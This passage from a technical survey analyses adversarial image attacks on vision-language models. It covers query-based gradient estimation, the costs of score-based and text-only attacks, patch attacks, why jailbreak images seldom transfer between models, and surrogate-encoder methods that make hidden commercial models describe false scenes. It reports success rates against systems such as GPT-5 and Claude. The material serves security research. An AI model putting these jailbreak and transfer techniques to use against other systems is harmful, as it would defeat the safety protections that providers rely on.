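These attacks needed far fewer than 304,000 queries, partly because most sought any wrong label, and a rough estimate of the gradient's direction is often enough for that. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 (32×32 pictures) and ImageNet (larger photographs) in which an attacker who recovered the signs of the top 20 to 30% of gradient components succeeded more than 70% of the time.

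The same work shows how much less efficient it is to guess directions than to measure them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on how many random sign patterns an attacker must draw to probably find one that lines up with the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, their formula gives about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1. That many draws is guaranteed to be enough, but a normal approximation puts the typical number at about 46 million. Averaging measured differences reaches the same cosine with 31 directions, or 62 queries, but requires a score that reflects very small changes.

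### Attacks on VLMs that return scores

Guan and colleagues tested direct estimation on three older open models, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Their method, ZO-SPSA, was allowed 50,000 forward passes, which are single runs of the model without calculating a gradient. On one A100 data-centre GPU, the search took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4. People then checked the models' answers to 100 harmful requests that the search had not used. The images jailbroke InstructBLIP on 83% of these requests, LLaVA on 73% and MiniGPT-4 on 60%.

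These rates are for images whose pixels could change without limit. With changes limited to ε = 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge, success ranged from 34% to 80% depending on the model and the type of request. The models were also weakly protected, since they complied with 5% to 50% of requests when shown an ordinary picture. For one type of request, the attack raised LLaVA's rate only from 44.0% to 44.4%.

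ZO-SPSA draws one new direction at each step, so on a 224×224 picture each step is hardly better aligned with the gradient than a random guess. Its success is still consistent with the formula above. The paper gives a limit of 50,000 passes, which allows 25,000 pairs, and if the gradient stayed constant, 25,000 directions would give a combined cosine of about 0.38. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives the limit as 50,000 iterations, which would double the number of passes because each iteration evaluates two pictures. It also reports search times of 22 to 55 hours on a second set of requests, compared with 3 to 9 hours for a white-box attack that needed 5,000 iterations.

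The white-box attack was therefore faster for anyone who had the model's weights. ZO-SPSA's practical advantage was that it used less memory, 16 gigabytes instead of 32 on MiniGPT-4, because it didn't store the intermediate values that a backward pass requires.

Extra queries did not reliably improve the images. The loss kept moving up and down within a band. In one test with a smaller probing step, the share of toxic answers was 54.0% after 10,000 iterations, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000. An attacker on a commercial service would have to pay for further queries to find out which image worked best.

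A service that returned the probabilities ZO-SPSA needs would still be a harder target, because the probing step is much smaller than one brightness level. Saving the two pictures in a pair as ordinary image files would round their pixel values and erase the difference between them.

### Searching fewer dimensions

The formula suggests that reducing d would reduce the number of queries. Chen and colleagues divide a 224×224 picture into 49 squares and estimate the gradient for one square at a time, so each estimate covers about 2% of the picture. Their attack jailbroke MiniGPT-4 on 98.2% of requests in one test set and 95% in another. Like ZO-SPSA, it needs output probabilities. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the attack on GPT-4o but don't report a measured success rate for it.

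Dividing the picture into squares does not by itself make the estimate more accurate for the same number of queries. One square has 3,072 pixel values, so a pair of queries gives a cosine of about 0.018 within it, seven times the figure for the whole picture. But covering all 49 squares takes 49 pairs, and 49 pairs used on the whole picture at once also give a cosine of 0.018. Any advantage must come from how the attacker works through the squares. Chen and colleagues update each square before measuring the next, so later estimates take account of earlier changes. An attacker could also save queries by skipping squares that have little effect on the answer.

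Another way to reduce d is to search only smooth patterns, in which neighbouring pixels change together. Suppose the attacker adjusts a coarse 28×28 grid of colours and enlarges it to fit the picture. The grid has 2,352 values, so reaching a cosine of 0.1 within it takes 24 directions, and 100 steps take 4,800 queries instead of 304,000.

The smooth patterns help the attacker only if the model is especially sensitive to smooth changes, so that the patterns contain more of the gradient than a random selection of 2,352 directions would. A random selection would contain only an eighth of the gradient's length. The overall cosine would then fall to 0.0125, the same as with 24 directions across the whole picture.

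*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) provides evidence that such a restriction can be useful. Its attack favours smooth, low-frequency patterns and uses the model's scores for the next token. The targets were two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 4B. The attack changed more than 40% of initially correct answers on MedXpertQA, a benchmark of medical questions with images such as radiology scans, pathology slides and electrocardiograms.

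The multiple-choice task suited this type of attack because the possible answers are single letters, so the scores for all of them are easy to obtain, and any wrong letter counts as a success. An attacker who wanted a particular false diagnosis in a written report would need much more control over the output. But the attack didn't require the model's weights, and even a changed letter can be harmful if a clinic relies on it.

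Colour pictures were easier to attack than pictures in which only the brightness could change. Restricting the changes shortens the search but also rules out some that would have worked.

### Why text-only answers are much worse

An attacker with text-only access has no f to put into the formula and must build a substitute. Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, use a small text encoder, which converts sentences into vectors, to measure how similar the model's answer is to the text they want. They add random noise to part of the picture and check whether the similarity exceeds a threshold. If it does, they count the noise pattern as a vote for changing the pixels in that direction, and otherwise as a vote against. They average the results over many noise patterns to get the next step.

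Similarity between sentences is a much coarser signal than a probability. If the software always picks the most probable token, a small change to the picture usually leaves the answer identical. Both queries in a pair then get the same similarity score, so the estimate is zero. A larger h will eventually change some words, but the two pictures may then be so far apart that the measured slope no longer describes the gradient at x.

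If the software samples tokens at random, answers vary even when the picture stays the same. Suppose the average similarity differs by 0.001 between the two pictures in a pair, while the similarity scores of repeated answers to one picture typically vary by 0.05. The difference between two single answers then has a random error of about 0.07, which is about 70 times the signal. The formula divides both the signal and the error by 2h, so when h is small, even modest variation in wording causes a large error in the estimated slope.

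Averaging n answers reduces the error only by a factor of √n, so the attacker needs about 5,000 times as many queries. The 304,000 queries for the small picture become 1.5 billion, and the bill on GPT-5 rises from $386 to about $1.9 million. Making h, the amount the attacker changes the picture between queries, ten times as large would cut the multiple from 5,000 to about 50, provided the similarity still changed in proportion. The attack can therefore become too expensive if the answers are noisy and the attacker can make only small changes to the picture.

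### Patches that rely on text alone

Attackers with text-only access need larger changes, which helps explain why they often use patches, small regions whose pixels they can alter heavily. Liu, Chen and Hu tried to make four older open models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, answer "I don't know". Exact-match rates across three sets of pictures ranged from 84.5% to 90.1%.

This is dictation without scores, which the argument above suggests is very difficult, but the difficulty depends on the sentence. "I don't know" is a short, natural reply to almost any question about a picture, so a model may already be fairly likely to give it, especially when a patch hides something relevant. A command containing a web address would start from a far lower probability, and comparing it with ordinary answers would give the attacker little guidance.

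HardPatch, the attack in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, also looks for the best place to put the patch. It divides the picture into 49 squares, blanks out each in turn and measures how much the answer changes. It then fills the most sensitive square with noise and refines the noise with further queries. If the attack still hasn't worked, it moves on to another square, up to four.

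Choosing the squares this way, rather than in random order, raised the average similarity between BLIP-2's label for a picture and the target text "Unknown" from 0.714 to 0.862. Blanking out squares without optimising the noise gave similarities of only 0.46 to 0.48 across three models, so the attack did more than hide part of the picture.

HardPatch reportedly uses 100 to 300 queries, and in one comparison it averaged 150 with a success rate of 81%. These counts are remarkably low and hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The stated settings allow up to 20,000 queries for each square, or 80,000 for all four, and a single update of the noise already takes 200. In another comparison, the paper reports 2.4 minutes per attack, enough time for about 1,440 answers at its estimate of 0.1 seconds each. Until someone resolves these differences, the average of 150 is weak evidence that text-only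 attacks need few queries.

Most of the results are also average similarities, not success rates. Ordinary pictures already scored between 0.37 and 0.52 against the target text on the open models. Under attack, GPT-4V averaged 0.759 and Claude 3.5 averaged 0.772, both below the 0.8 at which HardPatch treats a targeted attack as complete. The answers moved towards the target, but the averages do not show how often these commercial models gave the wanted reply.

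### Using queries to decide where to change the picture

An attacker can save many more queries by taking the direction from a surrogate. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, it is as good as an estimate from 3,040 queries, and the attacker can compute a new one at every step without querying the target. But it is hard to know whether the two models' gradients agree. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that surrogate-guided attacks on classifiers become much less effective when the surrogate and the target have different architectures.

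VISTA, the false-scene attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, combines surrogates with queries. It first asks the target model to describe the original picture. It then covers small regions with grey squares and sends three prompts for each covered version. One asks for a neutral description, one tests whether the model will accept that the target object is present, and one encourages the model to see it. VISTA gives the highest scores to the regions that change the answers most when covered.

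VISTA computes gradients on eight open encoders, then uses these scores to give more weight to the gradients in high-scoring regions and to allow larger pixel changes there. It needs so few queries because it never uses the target's answers to estimate gradients. The attacker uses them to learn the relative importance of a few dozen regions, not the direction in which to change each of 150,528 values.

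With 20 covered versions, the attack takes 61 queries per picture. It succeeded on 90% of pictures against GPT-5, 79% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same number of queries, AttackVLM, an older method that uses its queries to estimate a gradient, succeeded on 1% against GPT-5 and 0% against the other two. The next table compares the two methods with more queries.

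| Attack | Queries per picture | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 61 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AttackVLM | 241 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| AttackVLM | 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| VISTA | 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| VISTA | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| VISTA | 241 | 97% | 86% | 72% |
| VISTA | 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% |

The formula predicts AttackVLM's poor results. AttackVLM spread its 800 queries over eight steps, so the cosine at each step would have been at most about 0.03 even with exact scores, and it had only the target's text output. Without any queries, the same attack succeeded on 4%, 1% and 3% of pictures, so querying the target brought no measurable benefit.

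Comparing the two attacks is less informative about how best to use queries, because their surrogates also differ. AttackVLM started from a single older encoder, while VISTA used eight. M-Attack, which also uses several encoders but sends the target no queries, succeeded on 96% of pictures against GPT-5 and 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The surrogates can account for nearly all of VISTA's success on those two models.

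Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, since M-Attack fooled it on only 9% of pictures. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the map from VISTA, its success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 83% on Gemini. Knowing where to change the picture therefore seems to matter most on Claude, which surrogates alone seldom fool. But the map does not have to come from the target. The version that never contacts the target got its map from Qwen3-VL, running on the attackers' own hardware. It succeeded on 64% of pictures with Claude, slightly more than the 59% VISTA achieved by sending Claude 61 queries, although with 100 pictures the difference could be due to chance.

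These rates use the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3, and stricter thresholds lower them considerably. The results also depend on large pixel changes (ε = 16/255 for all the rates in the table). At 8/255, VISTA with 121 queries still succeeded on 82% of pictures against GPT-5, but on only 46% against Gemini and 5% against Claude.

The 121 queries in a successful VISTA attack cost $0.15 to $0.21 per picture, and the whole process takes about nine minutes. VISTA gets its pixel changes from open models, and they work only to the extent that they transfer to the target. It never estimates the hidden model's gradient, so its low cost does not show that an attacker can estimate that gradient cheaply.

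## Why an image that jailbreaks one model usually fails on another

An attacker can prepare a jailbreak image on a surrogate model with few or no queries to the target model, but the image usually fails on the target. In 2024, two research groups found that images which reliably jailbroke one open model did little or nothing to others. Researchers have since achieved some transfer between small open models, but very little to the largest commercial ones. They have proposed several explanations for the failures, but none accounts for all the evidence.

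### The largest test

Schaeffer and colleagues worked with more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built. The models paired several public vision encoders with language models from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, so the researchers could compare models that shared one part but not another. They optimised each image on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on requests not used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus rated the answers for harm and helpfulness, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%.

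Each image optimised on a single VLM jailbroke that model but had almost no effect on any other. This held whether the starting image was noise or a photograph, for all three sets of requests, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. It also held when two models shared a language model or a vision encoder. The encoder result is the most surprising, because two models with the same encoder start from the same image vectors and differ only in how they process them.

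An image that jailbreaks many models at once might have to exploit something they share, which could make it work on other models too. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore optimised images on three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it, even after much longer optimisation. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as jailbreaking one.

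### Where the images did carry over

Images transferred only between models that were nearly the same. In one experiment, four VLMs started with the same encoder, language model and random values in the connector, which converts image vectors for the language model. One VLM was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus more data. An image optimised on the first VLM scored about 87.5% on that model and raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

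A jailbreak image became less effective as the same model was trained further. The researchers optimised an image on a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that VLM. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model scored without an attack. A provider that keeps training its model may therefore disable an existing jailbreak image without knowing about it.

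A small difference in training was enough to prevent transfer. Some developers train the connector and the language model together from the start, while others first train the connector alone. An image optimised on a VLM trained in one stage had no effect on a VLM built from identical parts but trained in two. The extra stage changes the connector's values before joint training begins, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that transfer depends critically on how image vectors enter the language model.

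Attacking several near copies of the target produced strong transfer. Transfer improved as the number of attacked models rose from one to two to eight, and with eight the score on the target was close to the maximum. The two-stage VLM was again the exception, with no transfer even from eight similar models. An outsider rarely has eight near copies of a hidden commercial model, but the finding could matter for a company that lightly retrains a public VLM and keeps the result private.

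### What the negative result does not establish

Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that transferable attacks on VLMs are impossible. They attacked only open models and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they say that optimising the images differently might have changed the findings significantly. They also have no precise definition of "highly similar" models, so their results can't be used to predict how similar a surrogate must be to its target for an attack to transfer.

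Schaeffer and colleagues were sceptical of an earlier report, *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024), in which Niu and colleagues described images that transferred between open VLMs. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a jailbreak, so even nonsense could count. They also gave no success rate for ordinary pictures. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published example requests to the target model without a picture, the model gave nearly the same harmful answer. They also found that random variation in sampled answers could move success rates by about 10 percentage points, while many of the differences Niu and colleagues reported were about 5 points.

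### A model that turns pictures into tokens

The second negative result from 2024 concerns a different type of model, Meta's open Chameleon family, which converts each picture into 1,024 discrete tokens and processes them together with the text tokens. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked the smaller version, Chameleon-7B, by replacing this conversion with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. Their best image made the model give harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 requests not used in optimisation, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The same image succeeded on none of the requests with the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6 it succeeded on 10%, one request more than the 8.8% without an attack.

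This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the 72.5% appears to come from a copy of Chameleon-7B that still contained the approximation. In a related test that used a separate image for each request, such images succeeded on 70% of requests with the approximation in place and on none after the researchers restored the normal conversion. Since the images failed even on an ordinary copy of the model they were made for, their failure on other models is unsurprising.

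A second type of approximation provides a fairer test. Images made with it succeeded on 47.5% of requests to the ordinary Chameleon-7B, but still on 0% with Chameleon-30B and 10% with LLaVA-1.6.

Chameleon-30B is also a difficult target for any attack. It refused 98.8% of the harmful requests without an attack, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. Text attacks did slightly better against it. The researchers optimised 20-token strings on Chameleon-7B and added them to the requests. The best string succeeded on 6.3% of requests with Chameleon-30B and 41.3% with LLaVA-1.6. But text transfer was erratic, since the string that reached 41.3% was optimised on ten requests and one optimised on twenty reached only 7.5%.

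### Too many ways to succeed

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that text attacks sometimes transfer when image attacks do not because an image may leave the optimiser too much freedom. Each of their images had 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values with 256 possible levels each, which allows roughly 10^2,000,000 different images. A string of 20 text tokens allows roughly 10^100. Far more images may exploit peculiarities of one model than exploit something most models share, so a search would be much more likely to find an image that exploits one model's peculiarities.

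Attacking eight models at once might not solve this, because the image may still have many more pixel values than the attack needs. One of the training sets contained 416 requests with answers. If each answer has 20 tokens, the image has to make 8,320 tokens probable on one model and 66,560 on eight, which is still less than a tenth of the number of pixel values. If the problem behaved like a set of linear equations, it would take about 95 models for the number of tokens to match the number of pixel values. Neural networks are not linear, so this number is only illustrative, but the reasoning fits the finding that eight models were no harder to attack than one.

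There is also evidence that successful images are plentiful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, found two separate jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL-8B and tested 21 images along a straight line between them, of which 12 still worked. They then found a curved path between the same two images along which all 21 images tested worked.

However, the number of possible images cannot fully explain the difference. Even when changes are limited to ε = 16/255, a 224×224 picture has about 10^229,000 possible versions, and attackers have made false scenes within that limit that transfer to commercial models. The conjecture is therefore incomplete without a reason why having so many possible images hinders the transfer of jailbreaks more than that of false scenes.

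Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested the conjecture more directly by restricting the patterns an image could contain. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on other open models. They also reworded the requests to encourage compliance, so the image's effect is best measured against the reworded requests alone. The table shows the share of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, that each model fulfilled.

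| Target model | No attack | Reworded request, no image | With unrestricted image | With restricted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 80% | 93% |

On the first three models, the restricted image made a large difference, which supports the conjecture. On LLaVA-1.6, the new wording accounted for nearly all of the rise of 72 percentage points. Without the table's second column, readers would have attributed that rise to the image.

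Besides restricting the image, Cui and colleagues rewarded answers with roughly the right meaning instead of requiring exact words. Without this second change, the restricted image succeeded on 52% of requests with Qwen-VL-Chat, 17% with GLM-4.1V and only 3% with Qwen2.5-VL. Poor transfer therefore seems to come partly from leaving the image unrestricted and partly from requiring exact words.

The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. Cui and colleagues used an automatic classifier from the HarmBench project, which Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected because its verdicts often differed from their own. But a second measure, which scores from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, also rose with the restricted image. It went from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL. The transfer is real, though many of the answers were probably of limited use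 to an attacker.

The restricted images developed letter-like shapes. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because VLMs from different families all learn to read text in pictures. If so, the restriction helps by steering the search towards features that many models share.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Another explanation is that transfer depends on where an attack takes effect. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on input data, which all models receive in the same form, from attacks on representations, the internal vectors that a model computes from the data. They argue that attacks on input data can transfer because models trained on similar data respond to inputs in similar ways. Each model arranges its internal vectors differently, so attacks on representations should not transfer unless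 the arrangements happen to match. In their view, a jailbreak image behaves like an attack on representations.

Suppose that two networks classify pictures by brightness and roundness. One stores brightness in its first internal number and roundness in its second, and the other stores them in reverse order. Making the picture brighter affects both networks equally, but raising the first number counts as extra brightness in one network and extra roundness in the other.

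Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple network that computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers for the picture x, and w contains the weight given to each. A second network stores Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that rotates the list. The rotations cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Both networks therefore give the same output for every picture, and any change to the picture affects them equally. But adding the same δ to each network's internal numbers has different effects, because it shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

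Let δ be the most damaging change of a given length for the first network, and let Q be a random rotation. The ratio of the second network's output shift to the first's then has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H. Several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested use vectors of H = 4,096 numbers. For these, the second network's output typically shifts by 1.2% as much as the first's, and is equally likely to shift the wrong way. The chance of a shift even 10% as large, in either direction, is less than three in a billion. Random pixel changes have little effect for the same reason.

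The researchers then looked for the same pattern in trained networks. They took ten image classifiers with the same design but different random seeds, and optimised a single change to make 20 pictures from one class register as another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on other classifiers as on the ones attacked, or slightly less well, but changes to the internal vectors seldom transferred. Those made at the first layer occasionally did, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference.

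Gupta and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer between language models using soft prompts, the learned input vectors of prompt tuning, which enter a language model much as image vectors do. They optimised sets of 80 vectors to jailbreak one model and tried them on others with the same vector length. Across eight models from different developers, the vectors almost never jailbroke any model except the one they were optimised for.

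Soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models, often without losing any effectiveness. The researchers retrained a Llama model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 related models to test. The internal vectors of these models pointed in almost the same directions, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. A second measure of similarity, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 even for some unrelated models. Apparently, organising information in the same overall pattern is not enough for transfer if the vectors themselves point in different directions.

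### How well this account fits jailbreak images

In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues optimised text strings on two VLMs at a time and tried them on 14 others, without supplying any image. Success on the other models ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when the VLMs used related language models. This confirms that text jailbreaks can transfer between VLMs whose image jailbreaks do not, but the experiment mainly tested the language models, since the vision encoders had nothing to process.

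In the other experiment, they skipped the encoder and connector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These vectors did transfer between VLMs. For ordinary pictures, no two VLMs had similar vectors just after the connector, but VLMs with the same language model had very similar vectors at its final layer. The models therefore seem to diverge at the connector. This would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder and language model, and why an extra stage of connector training prevented transfer. An outsider cannot use this result directly, because a commercial service accepts pictures, not internal vectors.

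These findings are hard to reconcile with the failure of the soft prompts, which also entered language models as vectors. The most likely explanation is that many of the VLMs used the same language model or closely related ones, while the soft prompts had to work on models from different developers.

A more basic objection is that an image is input data. Every VLM receives the same pixels, so by the strict definition a jailbreak image attacks data and should transfer. Gupta and colleagues answer that text is the real data for a VLM, while an image acts more like a direct intervention in the model's internal activity, which they compare to a brain implant. That may be a fair description of a language model with an encoder attached later, but pixel changes do transfer between image classifiers, and false scenes transfer between VLMs. Without an independent way to decide which attacks count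 as attacks on representations, the account could be made to fit any result.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some visual attacks on VLMs have transferred, and they list three ways these attacks differ from the images that failed. Some changed the visible content of the picture, some made the model produce generally toxic text but not follow harmful instructions, and some aimed at one particular output instead of working across many requests. Nobody has established which difference matters most.

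The experiments also do not rule out excess freedom as a cause. A soft prompt of 80 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 327,680 adjustable values, while a text string has only a few dozen tokens. The soft prompts therefore differed from text in freedom as well as in where they entered the model. Both explanations can be true. Freedom would explain why a search tends to find images that suit only one model, and differences between representations would explain why those images fail on other models.

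The researchers mention further limits. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, the results of the soft-prompt attacks varied widely across random seeds, and the similarity measures do not guarantee transfer. Their VLM experiments did not include models like Chameleon, which learn from images and text together from the start.

### Images that stop working after small changes

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that a jailbreak image made for LLaVA-1.5 could stop working after small changes to either the image's pixels or the model's weights. Another model has very different weights, so an image this fragile would be unlikely to work on it.

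The images also came to depend more on fine detail as optimisation continued. After 250 steps, removing the finest detail had little effect on the attack. By 750 steps, removing one narrow band of it disabled the attack. This may be why Schaeffer and colleagues gained nothing from optimising for longer.

Such fragility is compatible with the continuous path of working images that Zhang and colleagues found, because a path can be long and still be narrow. The straight line between their two images left the successful region, and nine of the 21 images on it failed.

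Lin and colleagues tried to make their images less fragile, which improved transfer modestly. The success rate on AdvBench rose from 35% to 44% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 30% to 36% on Idefics3, another open model. If fragility were the main obstacle, the improvement might have been larger, although their method may have removed only part of the fragility.

These rates favor the attacker, because Lin and colleagues tried up to 100 images per request and counted a success if any of them worked. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 independent attempts. The main results do not include a comparison with 100 ordinary pictures, so it is unclear how much of the success on weakly protected open models came from the attack images and how much from repetition.

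### Results on commercial models

The improved attack by Lin and colleagues had low success rates on commercial models even with 100 images per request. Across three sets of requests, it succeeded 1% to 3% of the time with GPT-5, 1% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% to 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its improvement over a standard attack was large only in relative terms. On one set, a reported gain of 100% with GPT-5 meant two successes out of 100 instead of one.

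Cui and colleagues also tested their restricted image on commercial models, including three small or older ones. Their tests excluded the most harmful requests, which partly explains the high compliance rates without an attack.

| Model | No attack | With the restricted image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
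| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The percentages suggest that each model received about 50 requests, too few to be confident about any single row. The three small or older models all became more compliant, so the attack probably had some effect on them, but the table does not show how much of that effect came from the reworded requests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear increase in compliance, and Claude complied less often under attack.

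Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on the two larger models to their size. In experiments with open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target, and they lacked the resources to use a surrogate close to GPT-5's size. An attacker with a much larger open model might therefore do better. But commercial services also have stronger safety training and may filter requests and answers separately, and an outside tester cannot tell whether these defences stopped the attack or the image failed to transfer.

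Zhang and colleagues report more success on newer models. On GPT-5.6, their method's success rate was 25 percentage points higher than that of FigStep, an attack that writes harmful instructions in the picture. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 27 points higher. But the method relies on classifiers that learn from the target models' responses to earlier jailbreak images, so the attacker has to query the hidden model first. The result therefore does not show that an image prepared only on surrogates would have worked.

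## Why images can still carry a false scene to hidden models

Images that make one VLM describe the wrong scene often work on other VLMs too, whereas jailbreak images seldom do. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that their attack, M-Attack-V2, made Claude Sonnet 5.5 describe the wrong picture in 97% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 60%. They prepared the images on public encoders, without querying the targets. Several research groups now use this approach, and their results vary a great deal with the target model, the perturbation budget ε and how much of the false scene the answer has to contain.

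### Matching one picture to another

The attacker starts with an original picture, x, and a target picture, t, whose content the hidden model should describe. A public encoder f turns each picture into a vector. Encoders such as CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so pictures of similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors a and b agree:

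cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The attacker looks for pixel changes δ, none larger than ε, that make

cos( f(x + δ), f(t) )

as large as possible. Because the encoder is public, the attacker can compute the exact gradient and follow it in small steps, as in a white-box attack. The calculation involves no language model, prompt or chosen sentence. The attack works if the hidden model's encoder also places the altered picture near the target, because the language model then receives vectors much like those of the target picture.

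This can work even though, as Gupta and colleagues showed, networks arrange their internal vectors differently. Rotating two vectors together by a matrix Q does not change the angle between them:

cos(Qa, Qb) = cos(a, b)

A picture that matches its target on one encoder matches it less well on another, because real encoders differ by more than a rotation, which alone would leave the match unchanged. Zhao and colleagues measured how well pictures made on one encoder matched their targets on nine others. Pictures made on a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches scored 0.53 on another encoder with the same patch size, but averaged 0.32 on encoders with 14-pixel or 32-pixel patches.

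### Why several encoders help

A picture optimised on one encoder exploits that encoder's peculiarities as well as features that other encoders share. Averaging the gradients of several encoders strengthens the shared part. Suppose that each encoder's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length r, and that the private parts are independent. Averaging M surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the private part to r/√M. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the hidden encoder's gradient is then

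cos θ = 1 / √((1 + r²/M)(1 + r²))

With r = 3, the cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate and 0.18 for four. An attacker using exact scores would need about 9,600 queries per step to estimate a direction for a 224×224 picture as good as the one from four surrogates. Each additional surrogate helps less, because the part unique to the hidden encoder limits the cosine to 0.32.

Many real encoders learned from similar data by the same method, so they are not independent. Surrogates of one type may therefore share errors that averaging cannot remove.

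Zhao and colleagues also found that the best surrogates differ between targets. They tried four pairs of encoders, with both encoders in a pair sharing the same patch size. The pair with 32-pixel patches succeeded in 70% of attempts on Claude 3.7, compared with 5% to 16% for the other pairs. The same pair did worst on GPT-4o, where it reached 79% and the others 91% to 96%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A mixture of four encoders with three patch sizes reached 67% on Claude 3.7, 99% on GPT-4o and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who does not know which encoder the hidden model resembles can therefore use a mixture to cover several possibilities.

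### Why crops help

M-Attack (Li et al., 2025) compares random crops of the altered picture with crops of the target, so every region of the altered picture has to contain some of the target's content. Cropping also changes where the patch boundaries fall, which prevents the optimiser from using a pattern that works in only one position. Such a pattern could fail on hidden models, which may resize and divide a picture differently from the surrogates.

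However, crops make the gradient very noisy. Zhao and colleagues found that two crops could share most of their area and still give gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1. They attribute this to the fixed grid of patches in most current encoders. A small shift in the crop changes the content of every patch, which alters all the later calculations. An older type of network without such a grid gave much more consistent gradients.

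M-Attack-V2 reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of several crops before each change to the picture. If each gradient has variance σ², and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

For example, 20 crops with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the variance to 14.5% of σ² or less. Even an unlimited number of crops could leave 10%, because averaging does not remove errors that all the crops share.

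Cropping the target picture at random changes the vector the attacker is trying to match and may cut out the main subject. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the target only slightly and adds a few other pictures with similar content. In one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, removing crop averaging lowered the success rate from 68% to 57%. Removing the additional target pictures as well lowered it to 49%.

### From AttackVLM to M-Attack-V2

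According to Zhao and colleagues, AttackVLM (2023) pioneered targeted attacks on VLMs through surrogates. Its developers found that matching the altered picture to another picture worked better than matching it to a text. Another 2023 study, of Google's Bard chatbot, combined several surrogates and favoured pixel changes that still worked after small disturbances. In 2025, M-Attack added crops and surrogates with different patch sizes. FOA-Attack, also from 2025, matched the vectors of individual patches as well as the single vector that summarises the whole picture.

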